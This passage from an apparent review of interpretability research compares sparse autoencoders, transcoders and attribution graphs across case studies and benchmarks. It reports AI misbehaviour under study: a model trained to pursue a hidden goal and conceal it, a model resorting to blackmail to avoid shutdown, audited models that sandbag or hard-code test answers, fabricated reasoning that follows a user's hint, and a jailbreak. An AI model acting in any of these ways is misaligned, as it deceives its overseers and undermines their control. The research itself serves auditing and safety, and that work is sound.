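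The published case studies are successes, and the researchers called them a biased sample. They estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They didn't report the number of prompts or what counted as satisfying, so the figure is an impression rather than a measured success rate. They had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. It failed when an answer depended on reasoning spread over several sentences, or when the model copied an earlier word. When a graph did work, they usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it could take longer.

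### Dallas and Austin

When prompted with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The real graph has two branches that meet. In one, features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate features related to Texas. In the other, features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both make "Austin" more likely, partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features. Another edge runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut.

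When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features switched off, but the "say a capital" group hardly changed. The model's top answers became Albany and Sacramento, each with about a third of the probability. One would expect these answers if the model was still set to output a state capital but no longer had the information about which state.

They then replaced Texas with other places. To find the features for California, for example, they built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and switched on the new ones, at a multiple of their usual activation:

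| Replacement for Texas | Multiple | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still said "Dallas" each time, so the swaps are strong evidence that the model can use a separate representation of the state to find the capital. Places that were not US states needed a larger multiple, perhaps because their features fit less well into a mechanism for states. But the swaps don't show how much of the original 98% came through the representation of Texas and how much through the shortcut. An intervention at two or eight times the usual strength could easily overwhelm a shortcut that matters under normal conditions.

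### Planning a rhyme

The second prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, since a language model writes one token at a time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

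The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and these fed features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers also built a graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like".

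To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. With "His hunger was like a starving" already in place, this raised the probability of "habit" to 95%. When the model instead continued from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit", changing the structure of the phrase as well as its last word.

The researchers also had the model write the whole second line 500 times under each condition. Without intervention, "rabbit" ended 22% of the lines, while "habit" and "it" ended 34% each. Suppressing the "rabbit" features reduced that word's share to 2%. When they suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a feature for "green", 73% of the lines ended in "green", although it doesn't rhyme with the first line.

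The timing of the effect is the best evidence for planning. Adding "green" and suppressing the two candidates worked only at the line break. If the features only made a word more likely to come next, the intervention should have worked best just before the end of the line.

It is much less clear how often Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have lacked the right features. They also added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems and reported that the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They may have counted generously, since one of the successes they list ends in "a timid hare" rather than the chosen word. The test shows that the model can usually write towards an inserted word, but not how often it chooses one itself.

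### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues first traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the companion paper extended the analysis. The graph contains two parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds one for a sum near 92. The second path works out the last digit, using the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 described earlier. Combining the estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

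The feature labels are more reliable here than in most of the other case studies because the researchers checked each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The dispute over number codes still applies to the method as a whole.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers built a graph for the answer in this longer prompt and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

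The most convincing intervention used a text with no visible sum, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active. The journal dates from 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. After the "1" of the year, Haiku gave "995" a probability of 98.6%. Suppressing the lookup feature shifted the prediction to 1997 (55%) and 1993 (22%). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, whose sum ends in 8, the top prediction became 1998 (67%). The intervention is convincing because it produced a particular wrong answer that followed from the graph, whereas many interventions only make the right answer less likely, which could happen for many reasons.

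### Known and unknown names

When asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word.", a question about an invented person, Haiku apologises that it cannot answer. In the graph, features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also promote declining.

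Features related to the basketball player Michael Jordan suppress the "can't answer" group, both directly and by activating "known answer" features. If this is right, activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt should lead the model to make up an answer. When the researchers raised these features to five times their usual maximum, the probability that the reply began with a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%, and the top answer became "Chess", at 51%. Conversely, boosting the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt made a refusal the most likely reply.

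Another of the graph's predictions failed. Boosting the "unknown name" features should have made the model refuse to answer about Jordan, but even with those features at 20 times their usual maximum, the probability of "Basketball" stayed at 99%. Lindsey and colleagues reported that such failures were uncommon in their case studies, and took this one as a sign that their features captured only part of the mechanism.

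The mechanism also helps explain a mistake the model made without intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model had learned a lot about Karpathy but not a list of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. They also tried the reverse with Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, whose papers Haiku had said it could not name. When they raised the "known answer" features to 15 times their usual maximum, Haiku credited him with a work on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

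This is a plausible account of one hallucination. Finding out whether most hallucinations happen this way, or only those about half-familiar names, would take a study of many errors.

### Working backwards from a hint

In another case, a user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly, but in its written reasoning it gave the value as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 is 4. The graph traced the "8" to the user's 4 and to the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for either number moved the model away from 0.8.

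The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer and found that the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. This test alone would have shown that the reasoning depended on the hint, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The graph also showed that the model got its made-up cosine by dividing the hint by 5. It could not show why the model attended to the hint, because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed.

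The paper also examined a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, and found that pressure to finish a grammatical sentence helped delay the refusal.

### A model with a hidden goal

The case closest to a safety investigation used a variant of Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a secret goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents about an Oxford University study that had supposedly found odd biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained Haiku on these documents and then trained it to satisfy some of the biases. They also penalised it during training for mentioning the biases. The resulting model also satisfied others that it had only read about.

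Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no conversations. One feature responded almost only to text about the invented study or its biases. They then tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a user's message to an assistant, but on only one, a request for a poem, without that format. The researchers had expected it to be active only when a bias was relevant. They also found five related features, four of which were active in most conversations and almost never outside them.

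They suppressed these features in three situations:

- After a one-line poem, the model often added a verse about having written it. The probability of this fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, it told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. These shares fell to 6% and 0%.
- Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". With the features suppressed, it answered "Vegetables".

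In the graph for the soup question, the path from the bias features to "Chocolate" was quite weak, and stronger paths came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Training had rewarded the model directly for adding chocolate, and seems to have built a habit that no longer depended on the general goal. Suppressing the goal's features might therefore leave some of the behaviour in place in other recipes.

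The case shows that a CLT can represent a hidden goal and that the goal's features affect behaviour. It did not test whether someone could discover an unknown goal, because the researchers knew the goal from the start and could search for features about the Oxford study. Teams were set that task in a separate contest, discussed in the next section. The paper warns that the method would probably miss important computations in a real audit, so finding nothing should reassure developers only slightly.

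### From one prompt to a general claim

Each of these cases supports a tested hypothesis that, on a particular prompt, certain features were active and changing them changed the output roughly as the graph predicted. Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to the specific examples, and expect that even those involve further mechanisms they did not see.

A single example can refute a general claim. The carrot couplet, for instance, is evidence against the claim that language models never prepare a rhyme before they reach it. But even ten examples can't show how common a mechanism is, especially when researchers choose them from the graphs they managed to understand.

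Suppose a model uses a simple mechanism on 30 of 100 prompts and a complicated one on the other 70. Researchers can interpret 20 of the graphs for the simple mechanism and 5 for the complicated one, which is a quarter of all the graphs, as in the Haiku study. The simple mechanism appears in 80% of the graphs they understand, although the model uses it on only 30% of the prompts. The real bias could be larger or smaller, since nobody knows which mechanisms the model used on the prompts where the graphs couldn't be interpreted.

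A single graph cannot establish a general algorithm because it records only one run. For broader claims about Haiku, the researchers used other kinds of experiment, such as the 10,000 sums or the 100 messages with and without a conversation format. To study how far the model shares concepts between languages, they compared the features active on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. The proportion of features shared between translations of a paragraph was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. These results are better evidence of a general pattern than any of the graphs.

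### What a sparse autoencoder could have found

Many of these broader results did not require transcoders. Researchers could in principle have used an SAE to show that the hidden goal's features were active in every conversation, or that translated paragraphs shared features. They might also have found "rabbit" features at the line break and used them for steering. Ferrando and colleagues had already used SAEs to find features for known and unknown names, and had shown that these features affected whether a model tried to answer.

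An SAE alone could not have shown the links between features. For the Batkin question, it would not have shown that the conversation format activates the "can't answer" features by default, or that "known answer" features suppress them. In the addition case, it might have listed the rough and exact features, but it would not have shown how they fed into two separate paths. It also could not have separated the general goal from the chocolate habit as causes of the soup answer.

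Switching off one SAE feature and measuring the change in another shows only the total effect along all paths between them. If switching off the "Dallas" feature weakens the "say Austin" feature, the effect could pass through the "Texas" feature or bypass it. An attribution graph gives these two paths separate weights, and researchers don't have to suspect either path beforehand.

This advantage depends on the transcoder being faithful to the model. The interventions on the Dallas prompt confirmed that the Texas features matter, but they did not measure the shortcut separately. The finer details that distinguish a graph from a list of SAE features therefore have the least independent support.

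Lindsey and colleagues make a more modest case for graphs as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can often test a hypothesis with simpler tools, but they have to think of it first. The team believed it would not have guessed many of the mechanisms it found, though it had not recorded its predictions in advance. The rhyme study is the most persuasive example, since the researchers were looking for the opposite result.

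### Repeating the studies on open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's internals, so replications have to use other models. In the joint replications of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported a graph for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller open model, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features became active first, followed by "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths also ran directly from Dallas to Austin. The close match with the Haiku graph suggests that combining a two-step route with a shortcut is not unique to one company's model, although some of the original researchers took part in the replications.

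Small models can do less, and the mechanisms found in them were often less interesting. One exception was Hanna and Mueller's study of how Llama 3.2 1B handles ambiguous grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", in which case the suspect changed the file, or with "was discarded", in which case the file is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller found features that marked the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and they could change how the model continued by changing those features.

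For a word that rhymes with "bent", the graphs contained features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", as well as one for the correct ending. The model may combine several imperfect rules, or it may have a single rule for the rhyme that the transcoder has split into pieces.

Goodfire's study of how GPT-2 completes a range of years, described earlier, raised the same problem. Its graph differed from the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had previously found. Lindsey and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to features that respond only to particular starting years, which sparse training probably encourages. Goodfire suggested that combining graphs for many starting years might give a more general account.

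The Dallas result also held in another model. In GPT-2, a new method gave a different description of a behaviour that researchers thought they understood. The earlier and newer descriptions could both be partly right, because they divide the model into different kinds of parts.

### Models that work with images

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open model that takes both images and text. A separate vision encoder converts each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes along with the text tokens. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs, with 48 active features per token. Their training data combined ordinary text, captioned photographs, and questions and answers about images.

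Features were harder to label when they were active on image vectors, because a reader can see that a feature is active on the word "otter" but can't read an image vector in the same way. For each image vector, the researchers traced attention back through the last layers of the vision encoder and mapped the parts of the picture that had contributed most to it. They compared these maps across the images that activated a feature most strongly, then grouped the features and drew the circuits by hand.

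The study found that features combining a visual pattern with its meaning appeared only in the higher layers. Visually similar features also tended to be active together, which suggests that the language model keeps a partly visual representation instead of translating everything into word-like concepts at the start. Its cases included arithmetic in images, a hallucination about six fingers, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle. The study tested circuits by changing single features and by copying a group of feature activations from one circuit into a similar one, to see whether the behaviour transferred.

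These tests are weaker than those on Haiku. Yang and colleagues ran every intervention on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, and judged the changes in its predictions qualitatively. The interventions can therefore confirm that the replacement model works as the graph describes, but not that the original model works the same way. If a transcoder had learned the wrong mechanism, as in the toy network with the skipped step, an intervention could still have the predicted effect.

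*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1. Annotators judged the results of ten intervention experiments without knowing which images the researchers had altered.

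## Controlled comparisons on practical tasks

The case studies show that researchers can use attribution graphs to learn something about how a model reaches an answer, but not that graphs or sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do any job better than simpler tools. Testing for that requires a task that matters outside interpretability research, such as catching harmful requests, and a well-tuned simple method for comparison. SAEs have mostly done worse than the simple methods in several such tests. Researchers have tested transcoders this way only a few times, and hardly any of those tests included an SAE.

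### Detecting harmful requests

The usual simple competitor is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies an activation x by one learned vector:

score = w · x + b

Researchers fit a probe's weights w and bias b to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Each feature in an SAE's encoder has the same form apart from the nonlinearity, so an SAE is a large collection of ready-made probes, none of them fitted to the task. The SAE helps if one of these probes, or a small group of them, happens to match the concept.

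In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in requests to the open model Gemma 2 9B, in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks attached. Other requests looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocent with the text, such as count its words. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them mainly on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. They expected SAEs to do well here because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

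The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the main test. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fit it but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

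Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded information. On familiar kinds of prompt, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activation, but on the main test it scored 0.048 lower.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the datasets. One of the features that best separated the two original datasets responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison. That presumably helped the linear probe too, so the scores somewhat understate the SAEs' contribution. But the researchers also thought that a simpler method might have found the same flaws, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

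The team decided to put less work into improving SAEs. It also concluded that SAEs and related techniques, including transcoders, were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon. The experiments had tested only SAEs, so the conclusion about transcoders rests on their similarity to SAEs. The linear probe had also scored 0.999, so even a perfect SAE could only have tied with it. Smith and colleagues later doubted that a perfect SAE should be expected to beat the probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

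A single task is weak evidence, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached a similar result on 113 classification tasks. SAEs beat the baselines on some datasets, but the paper found no way of combining the two that consistently beat the baselines alone. The second finding matters more to practitioners, who already have the baselines available.

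Shabalin and Piotrowski extended this comparison to transcoders, testing them against the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. They tested eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In every model, classifiers that used neurons did at least as well as classifiers that used transcoder features. Even the transcoders' clear advantage on two-word phrases looks smaller on this kind of test, in which neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988. They caution that a classifier can be accurate even if no feature represents the concept, so these tests may miss a difference in what the features represent.

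### Steering a model towards a concept

The Golden Gate Bridge and scam-email features had suggested that SAEs might be more useful for steering, which requires changing the model's activations, than for detection, which only requires reading them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall.

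The simplest steering baseline was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. The benchmark also tested how well each method detected the concepts:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
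| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. It did far better than any SAE, and simply asking the model to mention the concept did better still. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE features, so each should have had a matching SAE feature.

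Wu and colleagues partly blame those labels, which a language model had written. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, about what a classifier gets by counting words, so the labels explain much of the detection result. They don't explain the steering result, which didn't improve at all. Linear probes were also excellent at detection but poor at steering, which suggests that a feature that reliably indicates a concept may not be a good place to intervene.

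Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark had underrated SAEs. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches that also seemed to affect the model's output. On Gemma 2 9B, the selected features scored about as high as LoRA for several of the sites, but still below prompting. However, the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier. Even if the result holds up, its practical value is limited. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

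Neither study solves the problem of choosing which feature to steer, but the links between transcoder features may help. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example in which a model has to name the colour of grass. Two cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features are active, and both seem to mean "green", judging by the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature mostly feeds later features for the six-character colour codes used in web pages. When the model has to give the code for green, inhibiting this feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

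To see whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked each group from most to least likely to have an effect. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 0.5 if the ranking is random:

| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
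| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The links to later features were ranked by virtual weights adjusted for how often the features are active together. They helped more than the promoted tokens did, but the improvement was modest. In a group of four, the right feature would move from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1. With so few candidates, a researcher could just steer with each one and see what happens, so the method would be useful only when there are many candidates or each trial takes a lot of time or compute.

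Goel and colleagues tried the approach on a safety-related case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model usually recognised the scenario as a test and refused. Only one of several features related to desperation had links that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail. They expect the approach to work for any direction in the residual stream, which would include SAE features, but they did not compare the two.

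### Finding a hidden behaviour

Detection and steering start from a known concept. In an audit, investigators don't know what they are looking for, which should favour tools that list a model's features without needing a concept specified in advance.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams tried to discover the secret goal of the model described above. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Despite their doubts about SAEs, Smith and colleagues cited this work as an example of a use they still found promising, which was exploring strange behaviour in a model. But one model and four teams are too few to measure how much any single tool adds, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

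Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of people, and tested it on 56 models instead of one. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. In each run, the agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

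The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only an ordinary chat. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the target's responses, without looking inside the target. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the target had to continue raw text, and to 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, a method from Marks and colleagues' work.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, though they did help on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation using documents that described this behaviour. The agent's successes on that model rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. On the same model, the agent succeeded 15 times in 16 with the text-continuation tool and 14 times in 16 with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about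 another model's activations.

In other cases, the SAE features gave the agent a useful clue, but it didn't follow it up. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A skilled person might have done better, so the benchmark may understate how useful SAEs are to experts. The SAEs may also have lacked features for some of the new behaviours, because the company Goodfire had trained them on ordinary Llama 3.3 rather than on the altered models.

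Another game tested whether a team could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that its researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the team. Some of the most active features in the sandbagging models looked suspicious, but similar features might have led the team to wrongly identify a model as sandbagging. The team also had no access to the original models for comparison.

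None of the 13 tool sets in *AuditBench* included a transcoder or an attribution graph. A graph explains one output, so it would probably be more useful late in an investigation, once the auditor has found an output worth explaining.

### Checking reasoning steps

Attribution graphs most clearly outperform simpler methods at detecting wrong steps in a language model's reasoning. Models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and a single wrong step can spoil the answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, a study led by researchers at Meta, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect wrong steps from the graphs alone.

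They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 features per layer, of which 128 could be active at once. After each reasoning step, they built and pruned a graph at the step's last token. A classifier needs inputs of a fixed size, so they summarised each graph as a list of numbers:

- general statistics, such as the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token
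- statistics of the nodes, such as their average and maximum activation, their influence, and how many are active in each layer
- measures of the graph's shape, such as its density and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output

A classifier made of many small decision trees then learned to predict whether the step was correct. It had no information about what any feature meant.

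The researchers tested it on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems in words. They compared it with five methods based on the model's output probabilities and five based on its activations, including two trained probes. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, and the first row gives the best of the ten baselines for each task:

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
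|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Graphs, trained on logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Graphs, trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Graphs, trained on word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Graphs, trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

The graph classifier beat the baselines on all three tasks when it was trained and tested on the same task, but it transferred badly to other tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than the best baseline, and in two of the transfers the classifier did worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error. However, it needs examples of each kind, which seriously limits its use for catching unfamiliar mistakes.

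Wrong steps are also rare (1.2% of steps in the arithmetic data), so even 92.5% is less useful than it sounds. With a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flagged 37% of the correct ones, while the best baseline would have flagged 63%. Out of 10,000 steps, the classifier would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms, so only 3% of its warnings would be right.

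It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the graphs. Most baselines need no training, whereas the graph classifier learned from thousands of labelled steps. The two trained probes scored between 53% and 56%, but their input was only an average of the activations over each step. No baseline used SAE features. When Zhao and colleagues removed the measures of the graph's shape, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3%. Some of those statistics, such as activations and the number of active features per layer, don't require a graph, so a classifier trained only on which features were active might have done almost as well.

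Two further results suggest that the method detects something real about the computation. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified, the arithmetic score was still 86.0%. They also used the classifier to repair a mistake. In evaluating (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model had multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model first added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature, but two examples don't show how often such repairs would work.

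The method isn't needed to check arithmetic, because an ordinary program can do that exactly, and the researchers used one to help label their data. Word problems are closer to a real use, but the method's lead over the best baseline was smaller on them, at about 8 points. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a tool for scientific study.

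### Explaining what a probe relies on

Since linear probes did so well against SAEs, another option is to use a probe for the task and an attribution graph to explain the probe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) did this for probes that detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Its graphs target the probe's score instead of a next token's score, so each graph shows which CLT features made the probe respond.

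A model can detect something that doesn't appear in its output. Given a report that quotes an insult, a model may continue with a harmless word like "removed", and a graph for that word would not explain how the model detected the insult. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared only in the graph for a toxicity probe lowered the average probe score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token graph always changed the token and lowered the probe score by less than 1.

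Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and producing text use separable mechanisms. The evidence is weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe's own features lowered the truthfulness score by less than a third and changed the token in a quarter of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing them left the score almost unchanged.

The graphs also gave some reasons to distrust the probes. Two features in the first layer explained much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs, so the probe seems to depend heavily on vocabulary. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews. For truthfulness, one important feature responded to place names, probably because many false statements in the data were about geography. These findings are similar to the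 one about question marks in DeepMind's dataset, and they could be valuable to someone about to rely on a probe. An SAE at the probe's layer might have revealed some of them with less work, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

In the paper's other main result, a model predicted how accurate a probe would be at each layer from 35 statistics of the graphs, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is less useful than it looks, because anyone who has trained a probe already has labelled examples and can measure its accuracy directly. The test also held out individual layers rather than whole concepts. From the middle layers on, graphs for neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, so the model could have done well by copying from those neighbours.

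### SAEs and transcoders on the same task

Nearly all direct comparisons of SAEs and transcoders measure the quality of the features, not their usefulness. Mazur and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders with identical designs on the image generator FLUX.1, and the transcoders balanced sparsity and error as well as the SAEs or slightly better in all six settings. In *Sparse Transformer*, transcoders recovered the known features better and had 3.8 times less error. The closest to a practical comparison is Paulo and colleagues' test with simple classifiers, in which the two methods performed about equally.

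This record therefore doesn't show that transcoders succeed where SAEs failed, because the two methods were compared with different baselines. In DeepMind's test, SAEs were compared with a linear probe that was almost perfect on harmful requests, while the best baseline on Zhao and colleagues' logic problems scored 58.8%, which an SAE might also have beaten. Transcoders might have lost to DeepMind's probe too, and their failure to beat plain neurons at classification suggests that they would have.

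Zhao and colleagues have released their labelled reasoning steps and transcoders, so others could run a fairer test. They could train the same classifier on SAE activations, on transcoder activations without the graph, and on the full graph, and compare all three with a well-tuned probe. If the transcoder activations did as well as the full graph, the graph's edges would have added nothing to this task. If the SAE activations also did as well, there would be no reason to use a transcoder for it.

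## Records of release, reuse and adoption

SAEs have spread much more widely than transcoders. By November 2026, about a dozen companies, research groups and individuals had published SAEs on Neuronpedia, the website for exploring features and graphs, but only four had published transcoders there. Attribution graphs reached people through a free web page, where users built thousands of them using transcoders that a few teams had trained for small models.

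### Open suites of sparse autoencoders

Outside researchers could not run their own experiments with the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 because they had no access to the models' internals. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs for every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and OpenMOSS released a similar suite, Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers studying these models could then download SAEs instead of training their own.

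Goodfire tried to turn SAEs into a product. In 2024 it trained an SAE on one intermediate layer of Llama 3.3 70B and let users steer the model through an online interface (Goodfire, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*). The company also published the SAE itself in January 2025 (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). It retired the interface in February 2026.

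Training an SAE also became easy enough to do as a side task in a paper about something else. Hanna and colleagues list dictionary-learning, SAELens and sparsify as established libraries for it. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs for two small Qwen3 models. The researchers trained them with sparsify's default settings and, apart from choosing the layers, did no tuning for the particular models.

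In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Each model has two sets, for a total of 544 SAEs, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The team also tried using the features in training. In fine-tuning, it penalised features for particular languages to stop the model switching languages mid-answer. In reinforcement learning, it amplified repetition-related features to make the model repeat itself endlessly, which it rarely does on its own, and then trained the model against these examples. The team presents both as demonstrations, so they don't show that Alibaba trained its released models this way.

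*Qwen-Scope* contains no transcoders. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open suites and lists transcoders in three of them, Llama Scope and both generations of Gemma Scope. In all three, the transcoders supplement a larger set of SAEs.

Other researchers reuse these suites. For their work on massive activations, Delisle and Tan tested 44 released SAEs from Google DeepMind, OpenMOSS and OpenAI, and another six from *Qwen-Scope*. Training all 50 themselves would have been very expensive.

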